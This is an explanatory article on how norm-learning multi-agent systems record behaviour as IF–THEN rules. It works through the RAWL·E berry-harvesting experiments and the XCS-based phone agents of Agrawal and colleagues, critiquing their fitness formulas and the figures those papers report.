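# Recording learned agent behaviour as precondition–action rules

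## Norms, policies and precondition–action rules

A precondition–action rule pairs a kind of situation with the action an agent takes in it, for example IF the call is urgent THEN ring the phone. Computer scientists who study multi-agent systems (groups of programs or robots that act in a shared environment) use these rules to record habits that the agents learned by trial and error. Once most of a group follows the same rule, the researchers call it a norm. The vocabulary comes partly from machine learning and partly from logic and the philosophy of law, and "norm" had several meanings before computer scientists borrowed it.

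### Learning a policy

The simulation in Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri's *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2025) is simple enough to illustrate the terms. Four agents forage for berries on a grid. Each loses a little health at every step, regains some by eating a berry, and dies when its health runs out. At each step, an agent can move north, south, east or west, eat a berry from its bag, or throw one to another agent.

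The *state* is the situation at one step. An agent in this world observes its own health, the berries it holds, the distance to the nearest berry and the well-being of every agent. An *action* is one of the options above. A *reward* is a number that the agent receives after acting. The baseline agents receive 1.0 for eating a berry, 0.5 for throwing one to another agent, −0.2 for trying to eat from an empty bag and −1.0 for dying. The *policy* is the function the agent uses to pick an action in each state. *Reinforcement learning* is any procedure that uses the rewards to adjust the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time.

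In the berry world the policy runs through a neural network. For a state s and an action a, the network computes an estimate Q(s, a) of all the reward the agent can expect from that point on if it does a. The policy, written π, takes the action with the highest estimate:

π(s) = the action a for which Q(s, a) is largest

At the start of training the estimates are close to arbitrary, and an agent may well try to eat when it has no food. It then loses 0.2 in reward. The training procedure compares the old estimate with the reward plus the network's estimate for the next state, and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the difference. After enough of these failures, the estimate for eating from an empty bag falls below the estimate for moving, and the agent habitually moves instead, though nobody programmed it to.

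That habit is hard to find in the network, which has two hidden layers of 128 units each. If every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, as is usual, the connections between those two layers alone carry 128 × 128 = 16,384 weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A single weight therefore helps determine the action in a great many states, and no weight stands for "move when the bag is empty". Different lists of weights can also produce the same policy. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list but leaves every action the same.

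Feeding the network a state reveals the agent's action in that state only. To find out whether well-fed agents share with hungry ones, a designer has to summarise the agents' actions across many states, and a rule is one way to do so.

### The parts of a rule

Woodgate and colleagues define a behaviour as a pair ⟨pre, act⟩. The first member is the *precondition* and the second is the action, and both are logical expressions, which means that each comes out true or false once its variables have values. "Berries = 0" is true of some states and false of others. "Action = move" is true of the steps at which the agent moves. A pair that one agent has come to follow is a *learned behaviour*. One that turned up in the berry world was

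IF high health, medium berries, low neighbour well-being THEN throw

A rule like this depends on someone choosing the threshold at which a value counts as "high". It also covers only the states in which its precondition is true, so other rules are needed to describe what the agent does when its health is low.

The commas in that rule stand for "and". The logical connectives are easier to see in a second example, from Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh (2022), in *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms*, where each agent looks after one person's phone and chooses between ringing and staying silent. (They call the precondition the antecedent, as many papers do.) An expression with "and", written ∧, is true when both its parts are true: *urgent ∧ caller is a friend* fits an urgent call from a friend and no other call. An expression with "or", written ∨, needs only one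 true part, so *in a library ∨ in a meeting* fits both places. "Not", written ¬, reverses the value, and *¬urgent* is true of every casual call. Everyday "unless" hides a "not". The norm "ignore a call during a meeting, unless it is urgent" becomes

IF in a meeting ∧ ¬urgent THEN ignore

A *predicate* is a statement with blanks for individuals. For example, Family(x, y) is true when x and y are relatives, so a single rule about Family(caller, callee) covers every pair of people in the simulation. Agrawal and colleagues use a simpler language. Their preconditions are lists of properties and values joined by "and", so expressing "or" takes two rules with the same action. Richer languages include first-order logic for relations among objects, temporal logic for order in time, and deontic logic for duty.

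### Regularity, adopted behaviour and requirement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. These rules typically show up as common regularities of behaviour, maintained by social sanctions and pressure. This is a reasonable description of human norms, but it combines a pattern of conduct, a group that shares the pattern and a reaction to those who depart from it. Among learning agents, any of these can occur without the others.

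A regularity in conduct is a pattern in what an agent does, and a single agent can have one. In *On Norms In General*, from the Gifford Lectures, the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright calls an individual's regularity a habit and a community's a custom.

An adopted behaviour is a regularity that most of a society shares. *Adoption* measures this as the percentage of agents in the society that follow a given rule. Agrawal and colleagues and Woodgate and colleagues both follow earlier work in calling a behaviour an *emerged norm* when its adoption reaches 90%. This threshold is a convention. Hollander and Wu (2011), in *The Current State of Normative Agent-Based Systems*, found that what counts as a majority depends on the problem, and that splitting a population can leave a subgroup in which the norm of the whole no longer holds. The threshold can be stricter in small societies. With four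 agents, all four must follow the rule, because three make only 75%. Adoption also depends on how general the rule is. An agent that rings for every call also complies with "ring for urgent calls", so one general habit raises the adoption of many narrower rules.

A behaviour is required when others expect it and hold it against anyone who doesn't comply. Woodgate and colleagues define a *sanction* as a positive or negative reaction to behaviour, which the learner receives as reward. The reaction may come from another agent, like a colleague who scowls when a phone rings in a meeting, or from the agent itself. Some of the berry agents receive an extra 0.4 when their action makes the worst-off agent better off, and lose 0.4 when they could have helped but didn't. Woodgate and colleagues compare the gain to happiness and the loss to guilt.

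A pattern can be universal without being required. In the berry world, agents with an empty bag moved in every recorded case, which Woodgate and colleagues summarise as IF no berries THEN move. This rule counts as an emerged norm by the adoption test. Yet an agent that broke it by trying to eat would lose 0.2 of reward, and no other agent would react. Von Wright gives the example of a custom in his own country, where guests thank their hosts after a meal. A guest who fails to do so meets with disapproval, though a foreigner may be excused. The two patterns look the same when written as IF–THEN rules, even though only the custom is backed by disapproval.

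Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2019) argue in *Norm emergence in multiagent systems* that a program built to maximise its payoff will choose whatever gives the highest payoff, without recognising that the choice is a norm or being inclined to promote one. They also warn that a norm may exist even when nobody is punishing breaches of it, so an observer who sees people doing something freely cannot conclude that no norm forbids it.

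The line between a harmful consequence and a sanction is less clear than these cases suggest. Hollander and Wu discuss a self-driving car that could take either side of the highway but suffers severe damage if it picks the side that others do not use. They count this as a form of enforcement even though no explicit sanction is needed. Under the narrower definition, which requires a reaction, the crash is only a harmful consequence. The narrower definition seems more useful for interpreting rules learned by reinforcement, because every such rule is learned from some reward and would otherwise count as enforced.

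Von Wright distinguishes descriptions from prescriptions by what people correct when rule and conduct disagree. If a planet departs from a supposed law of nature, astronomers revise the law, but if a driver breaks a traffic law, the authorities first try to change the driver's behaviour. A rule recorded from an agent's conduct is like the law of nature in this respect, because it is inaccurate if the agent does something else, whereas a requirement still holds when the agent breaks it. Partly for this reason, von Wright accepts that prescriptions are neither true nor false, although the condition under which a prescription applies can still be true or false.

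Sanctions can also shape the precondition of a rule. Agrawal and colleagues treat breaking a norm as one way that norms change. They start from two norms, "pick up an urgent call" and "ignore a call during a meeting", which conflict when an urgent call arrives in a meeting. If the benefit of answering outweighs the scowls it draws, the second norm may become "ignore a call during a meeting, unless it is urgent". If the scowls are severe, the first norm may instead become "pick up an urgent call, unless you are in a meeting".

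### Explicit and implicit, designed and emergent

Agrawal and colleagues call a norm *explicit* when it is held in a structured form that an agent can reason about, and *implicit* when it exists only in common behaviour. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) instead defines a norm as explicit if people in the community can state it exactly in shared language when they judge conduct, which includes proverbs as well as laws. Explicit and implicit norms can conflict over the same conduct, as on a road where the law sets one speed but everyone understands that the speed to drive is 75 miles per hour. For software, the structured-form test is more practical because a programmer can check whether a data structure contains the rule.

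Designers can write norms into a system before it runs, or norms can emerge as agents interact. Morris-Martin and colleagues consider the first method weak in changing societies, because all the agents need redesigning when circumstances shift. Some designers go further and make the forbidden action unavailable, so the agent has no decision to make about the rule. Morris-Martin and colleagues cite critics who deny that such a system operates through norms at all.

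Emergent norms avoid the redesign, and *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes them as adaptable. It also warns that, without explicit oversight, they can become entrenched and exclude agents that do not conform, which is most worrying when the norms govern access to shared resources. The paper also describes a hybrid in which designers supply initial norms, which interaction then modifies.

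In practice the two distinctions have tended to coincide. According to *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (2020), studies of emergence typically deal with implicit norms that agents come to share without deliberation, while in systems with explicit norms the agents learn of a norm from one another or from an authority and then decide whether to adopt it. This pairing is not necessary, since the phone agents of Agrawal and colleagues arrive at explicit norms with no central author. *Norm Augmented Reinforcement Learning Agents With Synthesized Normative Rules* describes a line of research that aims to convert implicit norms into explicit ones, because people can interpret a written rule and agents can pass it on.

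### From von Wright to rule-based agents

The precondition has its origins in philosophical logic. Von Wright's 1951 paper "Deontic Logic" applied modern logical techniques to obligation and permission. He writes in the Gifford Lectures' *Preface* that he came to doubt the paper on practically every important issue, and he worked out a replacement in lectures at the University of St Andrews that became the book *Norm and Action* (1963). The Gifford Lectures' *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of that book, describes a "norm-kernel" common to nearly all norms, consisting of a character (ought, may or must not), a content (the thing to be done or left undone) and a condition of application. An order to shut a window applies only when the window is open, which the speaker need not say. An order to shut it if it starts raining has a further condition that the speaker must state, and von Wright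 calls such norms hypothetical. Written as a rule, the second order is IF window open ∧ raining THEN shut window. The condition becomes the precondition and the content becomes the action, but the rule omits the character, so it doesn't show whether the agent must shut the window, may shut it or merely does.

Hollander and Wu found that by 2011 agent systems represented norms in four main ways: condition–action pairs, modal logic, strings of ones and zeros, and strategies in games. Programmers commonly wrote the pairs by hand and built them into the agents in advance, an approach that goes back at least to Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz in 1992. *Noe* (2021) uses a fuller format from Munindar Singh, Norm(subject, object, antecedent, consequent), which also records the agent bound by the norm (the subject) and the agent towards whom it is bound (the object). Agrawal and colleagues then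 had agents learn the rules for themselves and act on them. In RAWL·E, an agent design by Woodgate and colleagues, a neural network chooses the actions, and an added module records the network's regular behaviour as condition–action pairs while the network learns.

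## Recording a neural agent's behaviour as rules

A RAWL·E agent has three modules. The interaction module contains the neural network that picks actions, the ethics module produces sanctions, and the norms module stores the rules. The network is a *deep Q-network*, a multi-layer network that estimates Q(s, a), and it can run without the other two modules. For comparison, Woodgate and colleagues also built a baseline society of agents without the ethics module and recorded its rules in the same way.

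### One step of an agent

At each step of the simulation, the following happens:

1. The agent performs the action with the highest Q(s, a).
2. The environment returns a reward r and the next state.
3. The ethics module compares the well-being of all the agents before and after the action and returns a sanction F.
4. The interaction module adds the sanction to the reward, giving r′ = r + F, and uses r′ to train the network.
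5. The interaction module takes a *view* of the earlier state, meaning a subset of its features, and passes it to the norms module along with the action and r′.

The agent stores its experiences and trains on a random batch of 64 of them. A second copy of the network supplies the estimates for next states, and the program updates this copy every 50 steps.

The norms module comes last in this sequence and returns nothing to the network, so its rules describe the agent's behaviour without affecting it. A trained agent would act the same way if a programmer deleted the module or changed THEN throw to THEN eat in a stored rule. In the phone agents of Agrawal and colleagues, by contrast, stored rules determine the action.

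### How the norms module stores a rule

Each agent has a *behaviour base*, a list of its own learned behaviours. The society also shares a *norm base*, which holds the emerged norms. Suppose an agent in high health with a few berries throws one while a neighbour is doing badly. The norms module searches the agent's behaviour base for a rule with this precondition and this action. If it finds one, it updates the rule's score. If it doesn't, a component called the behaviour learner creates the rule

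IF high health, medium berries, low neighbour well-being THEN throw

and adds it to the base. Despite its name, this component does no generalising. It copies the view into the precondition and adds the action.

Because a match requires both the precondition and the action, the base can hold several rules with the same precondition and different actions. If an agent throws in some states that satisfy the precondition and eats in others, the base holds a rule for each action. The network may be responding to something outside the view, such as the distance to the nearest berry, which appears in none of the published rules.

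Every ten steps, the module deletes the lowest-scoring rules if the behaviour base exceeds its maximum size, which the paper doesn't state. At every step, the agents compare behaviour bases, and any rule that 90% of the agents hold goes into the norm base.

This test for a norm does not require each agent to follow the rule repeatedly. A rule enters the behaviour base the first time an agent acts on it, so four agents who have each thrown one berry under the same conditions can produce an emerged norm.

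The test is much stricter about how many agents must hold the rule, since 90% of four agents means all four. The paper doesn't discuss the consequences, but they seem important in a simulation about unequal resources. If three agents regularly share their surplus and the fourth never has one, sharing surplus cannot become a norm in that society.

### The fitness score

The score that decides which rules survive is called *fitness*. For a behaviour ζ, Woodgate and colleagues define it as

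τ(ζ) = num × r′ × λ^η

Here num is the behaviour's *numerosity*, a count of how often the agent has used it. The reward r′ includes any sanction, η is the behaviour's age, and λ is a decay rate, which has to be below 1 for the score to shrink with age. (Classifier systems, an older family of rule-learning programs, use the word "fitness" for how accurately a rule predicts reward.)

The paper doesn't give a value for λ, so the following example assumes 0.95. It uses the rewards of a RAWL·E agent, which receives 0.8 for eating a berry, 0.5 for throwing one, a further 0.4 if the throw helps the worst-off agent, and −0.1 for trying to eat from an empty bag. The counts and ages are invented.

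| Rule | Uses | r′ | Age in steps | Fitness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IF high health, medium berries THEN eat | 9 | 0.8 | 20 | 2.58 |
| IF high health, medium berries THEN throw | 6 | 0.9 | 10 | 3.23 |
| IF no berries THEN eat | 12 | −0.1 | 10 | −0.72 |

Without the decay, eating from a full bag would score 7.2 and throwing 5.4. With it, throwing scores higher because its rule is ten steps younger.

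The formula is less clear when a rule earns different rewards on different occasions. In the published version, Woodgate and colleagues write the reward as r′ at time t + 1, which is the reward from the latest use. On that reading, the latest outcome rescales all the earlier ones. If the sixth throw in the example made no difference to the worst-off agent, r′ would be 0.5 and the fitness of throwing would drop from 3.23 to 1.80, below that of eating.

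A similar problem arises if a behaviour's age is measured from its creation. Even a rule that the agent follows at every step eventually loses score, because its count grows by one per step while the decay removes 5% of the score. With λ at 0.95 and a constant reward, the score peaks after about 20 steps, so an old, stable habit can rank below a recent one.

As the last row of the table shows, each further use of a rule lowers its score when r′ is negative, a more awkward consequence that the paper doesn't mention. If an agent has tried to eat from an empty bag twelve times, the rule scores −0.72, whereas a single attempt with the same penalty and age would score −0.06. The module therefore deletes the most frequent of the penalised behaviours first, although a designer looking for faults would probably want to see that one most. If the threshold requires unanimity, deleting a rule from one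 agent's behaviour base also keeps it out of the norm base.

It is hard to tell how often this happens, because the paper doesn't list deleted rules. The module deletes rules only when the behaviour base is over its limit, and training also reduces the problem, since the network learns to avoid actions that bring penalties. Some behaviours with low rewards survive. Moving with an empty bag brings no reward unless the agent lands on a berry, yet that rule appears in the emerged norms of both societies.

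### The maximin sanction

The ethics module applies *maximin*, a principle that Woodgate and colleagues take from the philosopher John Rawls. Maximin ranks distributions by how well the worst-off person does, so an action is good if it raises the lowest well-being. An agent's well-being in the simulation is roughly how many more steps it could survive on its current health and the berries in its bag. The module sets the sanction by comparing the lowest well-being in the society before and after an action. The sanction is 0 if that minimum is unchanged.

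In the paper's equation and algorithm, the agent loses 0.4 whenever the minimum falls, but in the description of the experiment, it loses 0.4 only if it could have raised the minimum and chose another action. For example, suppose an agent with an empty bag walks towards a berry while a starving neighbour loses a little more health. The walker would be penalised under the equation but perhaps not under the description, because it had nothing to give. Every agent loses health at every step, so the penalty would be very common under the equation. The choice between the two versions also affects the recorded rules, because r′ is part of every rule's fitness.

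Woodgate and colleagues didn't want RAWL·E agents to do better simply because they received more reward, so they gave these agents 0.8 for eating a berry or foraging where one grows, against 1.0 for baseline agents. They kept the reward for throwing at 0.5 for both. This makes the totals more comparable, but it also makes eating less attractive relative to throwing. A baseline agent gets half as much for throwing as for eating, while a RAWL·E agent whose throw helps the worst-off gets slightly more for throwing, at 0.9 against 0.8. Some of the extra throwing in RAWL·E societies may come from the lower reward for eating, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of the sanction.

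### The berry-harvesting experiment

Woodgate and colleagues compared the two kinds of society in two scenarios, each starting with four agents and twelve berries. In the *capabilities harvest*, on an 8 by 4 grid, some berries grow on the ground, where only short agents can see them, and others grow in trees, where only tall agents can. In the *allotment harvest*, on a 16 by 4 grid, each agent may harvest only its own plot, and some plots have more berries than others. In both scenarios, an agent can throw berries across the grid to feed another agent that has no access to them.

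Each test consisted of 2,000 episodes. An episode ended after 50 steps, or earlier if all the agents died. The final exploration rate was zero, so the recorded actions all came from the network's estimates and none were random.

Many of the same norms emerged in both societies. Agents with no berries moved. In the capabilities harvest, agents with low health and some berries ate. Agents with medium health and some berries either ate or threw, depending on the agents' well-being. Even baseline agents had norms of throwing, as expected when each throw earns them 0.5.

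The norms differed most clearly for healthy agents. In the allotment harvest, baseline agents with high health and some berries ate them, while the norms of RAWL·E societies included throwing in that situation. In the capabilities harvest, RAWL·E societies developed the norm IF high health THEN throw, while baseline societies had no norms for high health. Woodgate and colleagues conclude that cooperative norms in RAWL·E societies are more general. The unanimity requirement may also help explain the capabilities result, because a rule about high health can emerge only if all four agents have been in high health. That may have been rarer in the baseline society, where the worst-off did worse.

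The paper also compares the cooperative norms, meaning those that end in THEN throw, by fitness and numerosity. The standard deviations are in brackets.

| Scenario | Score | Baseline mean | RAWL·E mean | Reported effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | Fitness | 25.61 (41.28) | 57.62 (83.44) | 0.30 |
| Capabilities | Numerosity | 14.61 (16.40) | 26.58 (20.54) | 0.25 |
| Allotment | Fitness | 46.50 (84.59) | 64.34 (92.51) | 0.26 |
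| Allotment | Numerosity | 26.32 (24.57) | 41.94 (32.28) | 0.26 |

The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. On the paper's scale, values from 0.2 to 0.5 are small and those from 0.5 to 0.8 are medium. The reported effects don't follow from the means and standard deviations beside them. If the two groups are equal in size, those figures give about 0.49, 0.64, 0.20 and 0.54, from top to bottom, and no other weighting would produce the printed values. So the difference in how often agents used cooperative norms looks medium rather than small.

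Numerosity is the better score for this comparison because it only counts how often a norm is used. Fitness also includes r′, and a throw that helps the worst-off agent adds 0.4 more to r′ for a RAWL·E agent than for a baseline agent. A cooperative norm could therefore have higher fitness in a RAWL·E society even if agents in both societies used it equally often. Numerosity was 82% higher in the capabilities harvest and 59% higher in the allotment harvest. The counts probably pool all four agents, since a single agent has at most 50 steps in an episode and its counts could not have a mean of 42 with a standard deviation of 32.

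### Welfare and inequality

The RAWL·E societies were more equal, and their worst-off members did better. The table below gives inequality as the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when inequality is at its most extreme.

| Measure | Capabilities, baseline | Capabilities, RAWL·E | Allotment, baseline | Allotment, RAWL·E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inequality of well-being | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
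| Lowest well-being | 5.81 | 7.69 | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 35.25 | 37.05 | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Total berries eaten | 16.52 | 16.96 | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Episode length in steps | 38.07 | 40.50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The paper's running text gives total well-being in the baseline allotment society as 20.60 instead of 51.50. This is almost certainly a slip, because the reported effect size of 0.64 fits 51.50 but not 20.60. The number of berries that RAWL·E societies ate in the same scenario is also 20.60.

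The gains in minimum well-being are very large, with a Cohen's d of 3.71 in the capabilities harvest and 3.09 in the allotment harvest. The gains in survival are negligible, at 0.18 and 0.11. The number of berries eaten didn't differ significantly, either in total or for the agent that ate least, so the test doesn't support the statement in Woodgate and colleagues' summary that higher consumption indicates better social welfare. The sanction seems more likely to have changed who held the berries than how many the society ate.

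According to the hypotheses, the norms that emerge in RAWL·E societies *lead to* these outcomes. This is reasonable if "norms" refers to the agents' shared habits, since throwing berries to hungry agents does raise the minimum. But the stored rules cannot have caused these outcomes, because no agent consults them. The experiment varied the rewards, which changed the networks, and the changed networks produced both the new outcomes and the new rules.

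Some of the printed settings must also differ from those used to produce the results. Agents start with a health of 5.0 and lose 0.01 per step, so after 50 steps they would still have 4.5 and none could die. Yet the average episode ended before the fiftieth step, which requires all four agents to have died in some episodes. The paper reports that RAWL·E societies did better in every setting tested, including one where agents lost health faster, at 0.1 per step, so the direction of the findings is probably more reliable than the exact figures.

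### Merging specific rules into general ones

A behaviour base contains only specific rules, one for each combination of view and action that has occurred. The more general rules in the paper come from a later step. After the simulations, Woodgate and colleagues pooled the emerged norms of all 2,000 episodes into one list for each society and scenario, and then combined preconditions that led to the same action. In the RAWL·E societies, for example, the list included

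IF low health, no berries THEN move

IF medium health, no berries THEN move

IF high health, no berries THEN move

Joining the three preconditions with "or" gives *(low health ∨ medium health ∨ high health) ∧ no berries*. An agent's health always has one of the three labels, so the expression in brackets is always true and can be left out. This leaves the rule IF no berries THEN move.

This simplification loses nothing when the specific rules cover every case, but they don't always. The baseline society in the capabilities harvest had norms for low and medium health only, so IF no berries THEN move extends to healthy agents, for whom no norm had emerged. The extension is probably harmless, since an agent with an empty bag can do little except move. The general norm IF high health THEN throw is less accurate. In the same society, agents with high health and no berries moved because they had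 nothing to throw. Read literally, the two rules contradict each other for a healthy agent with an empty bag, and the throwing norm should be IF high health ∧ ¬no berries THEN throw.

Pooling also hides how common a norm was. The combined list contains every norm that emerged in any episode, and the published diagrams don't show frequencies, so a norm that appeared in one of 2,000 episodes looks the same as one that appeared in all of them.

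### Any logical expression, or a few labels

Because the definition of a behaviour allows any logical expression in either part, it would permit a rule such as

IF berries ≥ 1 ∧ health ≥ 0.6 ∧ ¬(own well-being is the lowest) THEN throw to the agent with the lowest well-being

An agent needs a health of at least 0.6 to throw. The rules that the module recorded are much simpler and use labels instead of numbers. They describe health as low, medium or high, and the bag as having no berries or a medium number. Well-being, which the diagrams label as days left to live, is also low, medium or high. Each precondition joins these labels with "and", without using "or", "not" or comparisons between agents.

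The rules also record actions coarsely. The network chooses among four directions, but the rules record all of them as "move". They record a throw without naming the recipient, so even a norm with low neighbour well-being in its precondition doesn't show that the berry went to the neighbour who needed it. This omission is considerable because the system's sanction depends on what happens to the worst-off agent.

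The labels are useful because the norms module counts a behaviour by finding an exact match in the behaviour base, and an agent's health changes at every step. If preconditions contained the exact health value, hardly any rule would match a second time, so nearly every numerosity would be one and four agents would almost never hold the same rule. With three labels for health, thousands of different states fall under the same few preconditions, so habits can be counted. However, the results depend on where the designer draws the line between medium and high, which the paper doesn't report. Moving that line could make some norms appear and others vanish without any change in the agents' behaviour.

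A richer language would need a way to search for preconditions as well as finer labels. To record a precondition containing "or" or "not", a program has to compare many candidate expressions and choose the one that best fits the agent's actions. The behaviour learner does not do this, because it takes its precondition directly from the current view. In RAWL·E, generalisation happens only when the researchers merge the rules afterwards.

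### Later work by the same group

The group has since developed the ethics module further than the norms module. In *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025) present PriENE, an agent that averages the sanctions from several ethical principles, including maximin and utilitarianism, which favours the highest total well-being. They tested it for 1,000 episodes of up to 200 steps in another berry world, where each agent can collect only one colour of berry. The Gini index for berries was 0.37 with the combined principles, 0.42 with maximin alone and 0.43 for agents guided only by self-interest.

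In these preliminary results, the worst-off agent accumulated an average of 2.09 berries in maximin societies and 2.06 in self-interested ones, almost no improvement. This fits the earlier RAWL·E experiment, in which maximin substantially raised the lowest well-being but made no significant difference to the fewest berries eaten. Woodgate and Ajmeri describe no norms module for PriENE and leave social norms to future work.

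In *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, a summary of her doctoral research, Woodgate (2025) names interpretability as another direction for future work. She argues that the people affected by an agent's decision should be able to gain some qualitative understanding of it, because knowing the reasons for a decision helps them evaluate it. *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, a workshop paper by Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, distinguishes interpretability from transparency, which it describes as observers' ability to freely observe information about a system.

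## Agents whose rules choose their actions

Agrawal and colleagues built their phone agents with rules instead of a neural network. Each agent finds the rules in its list that apply to an incoming call, then rings or stays silent according to their combined weight. These rules are the agent's policy, whereas a RAWL·E agent's rules only describe its policy.

A *socially intelligent genetic agent*, or SIGA, uses a genetic algorithm to breed new rules from old ones. The basic version, NSIGA, learns from the sanctions its actions bring. XSIGA also explains its actions to the people nearby and considers their explanations before sanctioning them.

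Both versions adapt XCS, a rule-learning algorithm in the family of learning classifier systems ("classifier" is an old word for a rule). According to the call for papers for the journal *Evolutionary Computation*'s *Special Issue on the ‘30th Anniversary of XCS’*, John Holland conceived these systems in the mid-1970s as models of adaptive agents, and Stewart Wilson proposed XCS in the mid-1990s.

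### From a call to an action

A call's context is where the callee is (home, party, meeting, library or emergency room), who is calling (family, friend, colleague or stranger) and whether the call is urgent. The agent first gathers its *match set*, every rule whose precondition is true in that context. An urgent call from family during a meeting matches IF urgent THEN ring and IF in a meeting THEN ignore, but not IF at home THEN ring.

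If the matching rules recommend too few different actions, the agent makes up new rules, a step called *covering*. It randomly picks some properties of the current context as the precondition and adds a random action. A new agent has no rules, so its first ones are guesses that fit the current context but aren't based on experience.

Every rule carries four numbers. The *reward prediction* p estimates the reward for following the rule, and the *prediction error* ε estimates how far off that prediction tends to be. *Fitness* F, in this system, measures how accurately the rule predicts reward. *Numerosity* is the number of copies of the rule. With a set probability the agent explores by acting at random. Otherwise it computes a value for each action and takes the action with the highest:

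value of an action = the sum of F × p over the matching rules that recommend it

Suppose Alice is in a meeting when a family member makes an urgent call. The rules below come from an example by Agrawal and colleagues, with invented numbers.

| Rule | Predicted reward p | Fitness F | F × p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IF urgent THEN ring | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| IF caller is family THEN ring | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
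| IF in a meeting THEN ignore | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Ringing is worth 0.48 + 0.15 = 0.63 and ignoring is worth 0.60, so Alice's agent rings, even though the meeting rule, which favours ignoring, has the highest score of the three. A stored rule in this design is more like a weighted vote than a description of what the agent always does, so predicting the action requires all the matching rules and their numbers.

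The result also depends on adding the scores. Agrawal and colleagues describe this step only as an aggregate of fitness-weighted predictions, but in their example they compare the combined value of the two ringing norms with the value of the ignoring norm, which suggests a sum. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, also use a sum and multiply each term by the rule's numerosity. XCSF, a relative of XCS described in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* (2026), uses a fitness-weighted average instead. With an average, ringing would score 0.63 / 0.90 = 0.70 and ignoring 0.75, so Alice's phone would stay silent. With a sum, each additional overlapping rule for ringing makes an agent more likely to ring, provided the rule's prediction is positive.

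### Learning from the reward

Now suppose that two colleagues in the meeting object, and the reward comes out at zero. The agent forms its *action set*, the matching rules that recommended the action it took. It updates only these, because it can't know what ignoring the call would have brought. The reward r changes each rule's prediction first and then its error:

p ← p + β(r − p)

ε ← ε + β(|r − p| − ε)

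The learning rate β is 0.1 in the experiment, so each number moves a tenth of the way towards the latest evidence. The agent then converts the error into an accuracy κ:

κ = 1 if ε < ε₀, and otherwise κ = α(ε/ε₀)^−ν

Agrawal and colleagues set the error threshold ε₀ to 0.01, the scaling factor α to 0.1 and the exponent ν to 5. Below the threshold, a rule counts as fully accurate. Above it, accuracy falls steeply, and doubling the error divides κ by 2⁵ = 32. Finally, the agent compares each rule with the others in the action set and moves its fitness towards the result:

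κ′ = κ / (the sum of κ over the action set)

F ← F + β(κ′ − F)

If the errors before the call were 0.20 for the urgent rule and 0.40 for the family rule, the update goes as follows.

| Rule | Prediction | Error | Relative accuracy κ′ | Fitness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IF urgent THEN ring | 0.80 → 0.72 | 0.200 → 0.252 | 0.91 | 0.60 → 0.63 |
| IF caller is family THEN ring | 0.50 → 0.45 | 0.400 → 0.405 | 0.09 | 0.30 → 0.28 |

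The value of ringing drops to 0.58. The meeting rule hasn't changed, so ignoring is still worth 0.60, and the agent will ignore the next call of this kind unless it explores.

### What fitness measures

The urgent rule's fitness rose even though the reward was far lower than the rule predicted. Fitness depends on how the rules' prediction records compare, and the urgent rule's record is still much better than the family rule's.

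A rule can therefore have high fitness but bring a low reward. Suppose a callee loses 1.50 whenever the agent rings for a stranger's casual call, and the agent counts only the callee's payoff. The rule IF stranger ∧ ¬urgent THEN ring brings −1.50 every time, so with enough experience its error approaches zero and its accuracy reaches 1. Keeping this rule in XCS is useful because its reliable prediction of −1.50 stops the agent from ringing. RAWL·E's fitness score would rank the same rule near the bottom.

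High fitness doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Lanzi (2003), in *Using Raw Accuracy to Estimate Classifier Fitness in XCS*, points out that a rule with no competitors in its situation becomes fit even if it predicts badly. This happens because κ′ is always 1 when the action set contains a single rule. In the example above, the meeting rule is the only one that recommends ignoring, so its fitness would climb towards 1 each time the agent ignored such a call, however erratic the rewards. Lanzi recommends judging a rule's accuracy by its prediction error. He also tested versions of XCS that use raw accuracy as fitness, and concluded that Wilson's relative measure still seemed to offer the best trade-off.

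These numbers are easy to misread. In an example from Tzeng and colleagues, an agent has two matching rules for wearing a mask, with fitness 0.3 and 0.8, and two against, with fitness 0.7 and 0.2. The total fitness is 1.1 for wearing the mask and 0.9 against, yet Tzeng and colleagues conclude that the agent doesn't wear it. Under their formula, that is possible only if the predicted rewards or numerosities, which the example omits, change the result.

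### Merging, breeding and deleting rules

After an update, XCS looks for rules it can merge. *Subsumption* replaces a rule with a more general one that recommends the same action and has a smaller prediction error. Agrawal and colleagues give this pair:

IF urgent ∧ caller is a friend THEN ring

IF urgent THEN ring

If the friend rule is more error-prone, the shorter rule may absorb it and gain a copy, increasing its numerosity. Extra copies protect a rule against accidental deletion. A rule can absorb only rules in the same action set, which all recommend the same action, so a general rule for ringing can't absorb an exception that recommends ignoring.

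The genetic algorithm creates new rules. It runs only when the rules in the action set have enough experience on average, so that their numbers have time to settle. It draws 30% of the action set at random, takes the two fittest of those rules as parents, and produces two children by *crossover* and *mutation*.

Crossover swaps properties between the parents at random. For example, the parents could be IF urgent ∧ caller is a friend THEN ring and IF at home THEN ring. Swapping only the urgency condition then gives IF caller is a friend THEN ring and IF urgent ∧ at home THEN ring. Mutation removes a condition or adds one from the current context. It could shorten IF urgent ∧ caller is a friend THEN ring to IF urgent THEN ring, or add "at home" if the callee is at home. A parent immediately absorbs its child if the parent is more general and has an error below the threshold.

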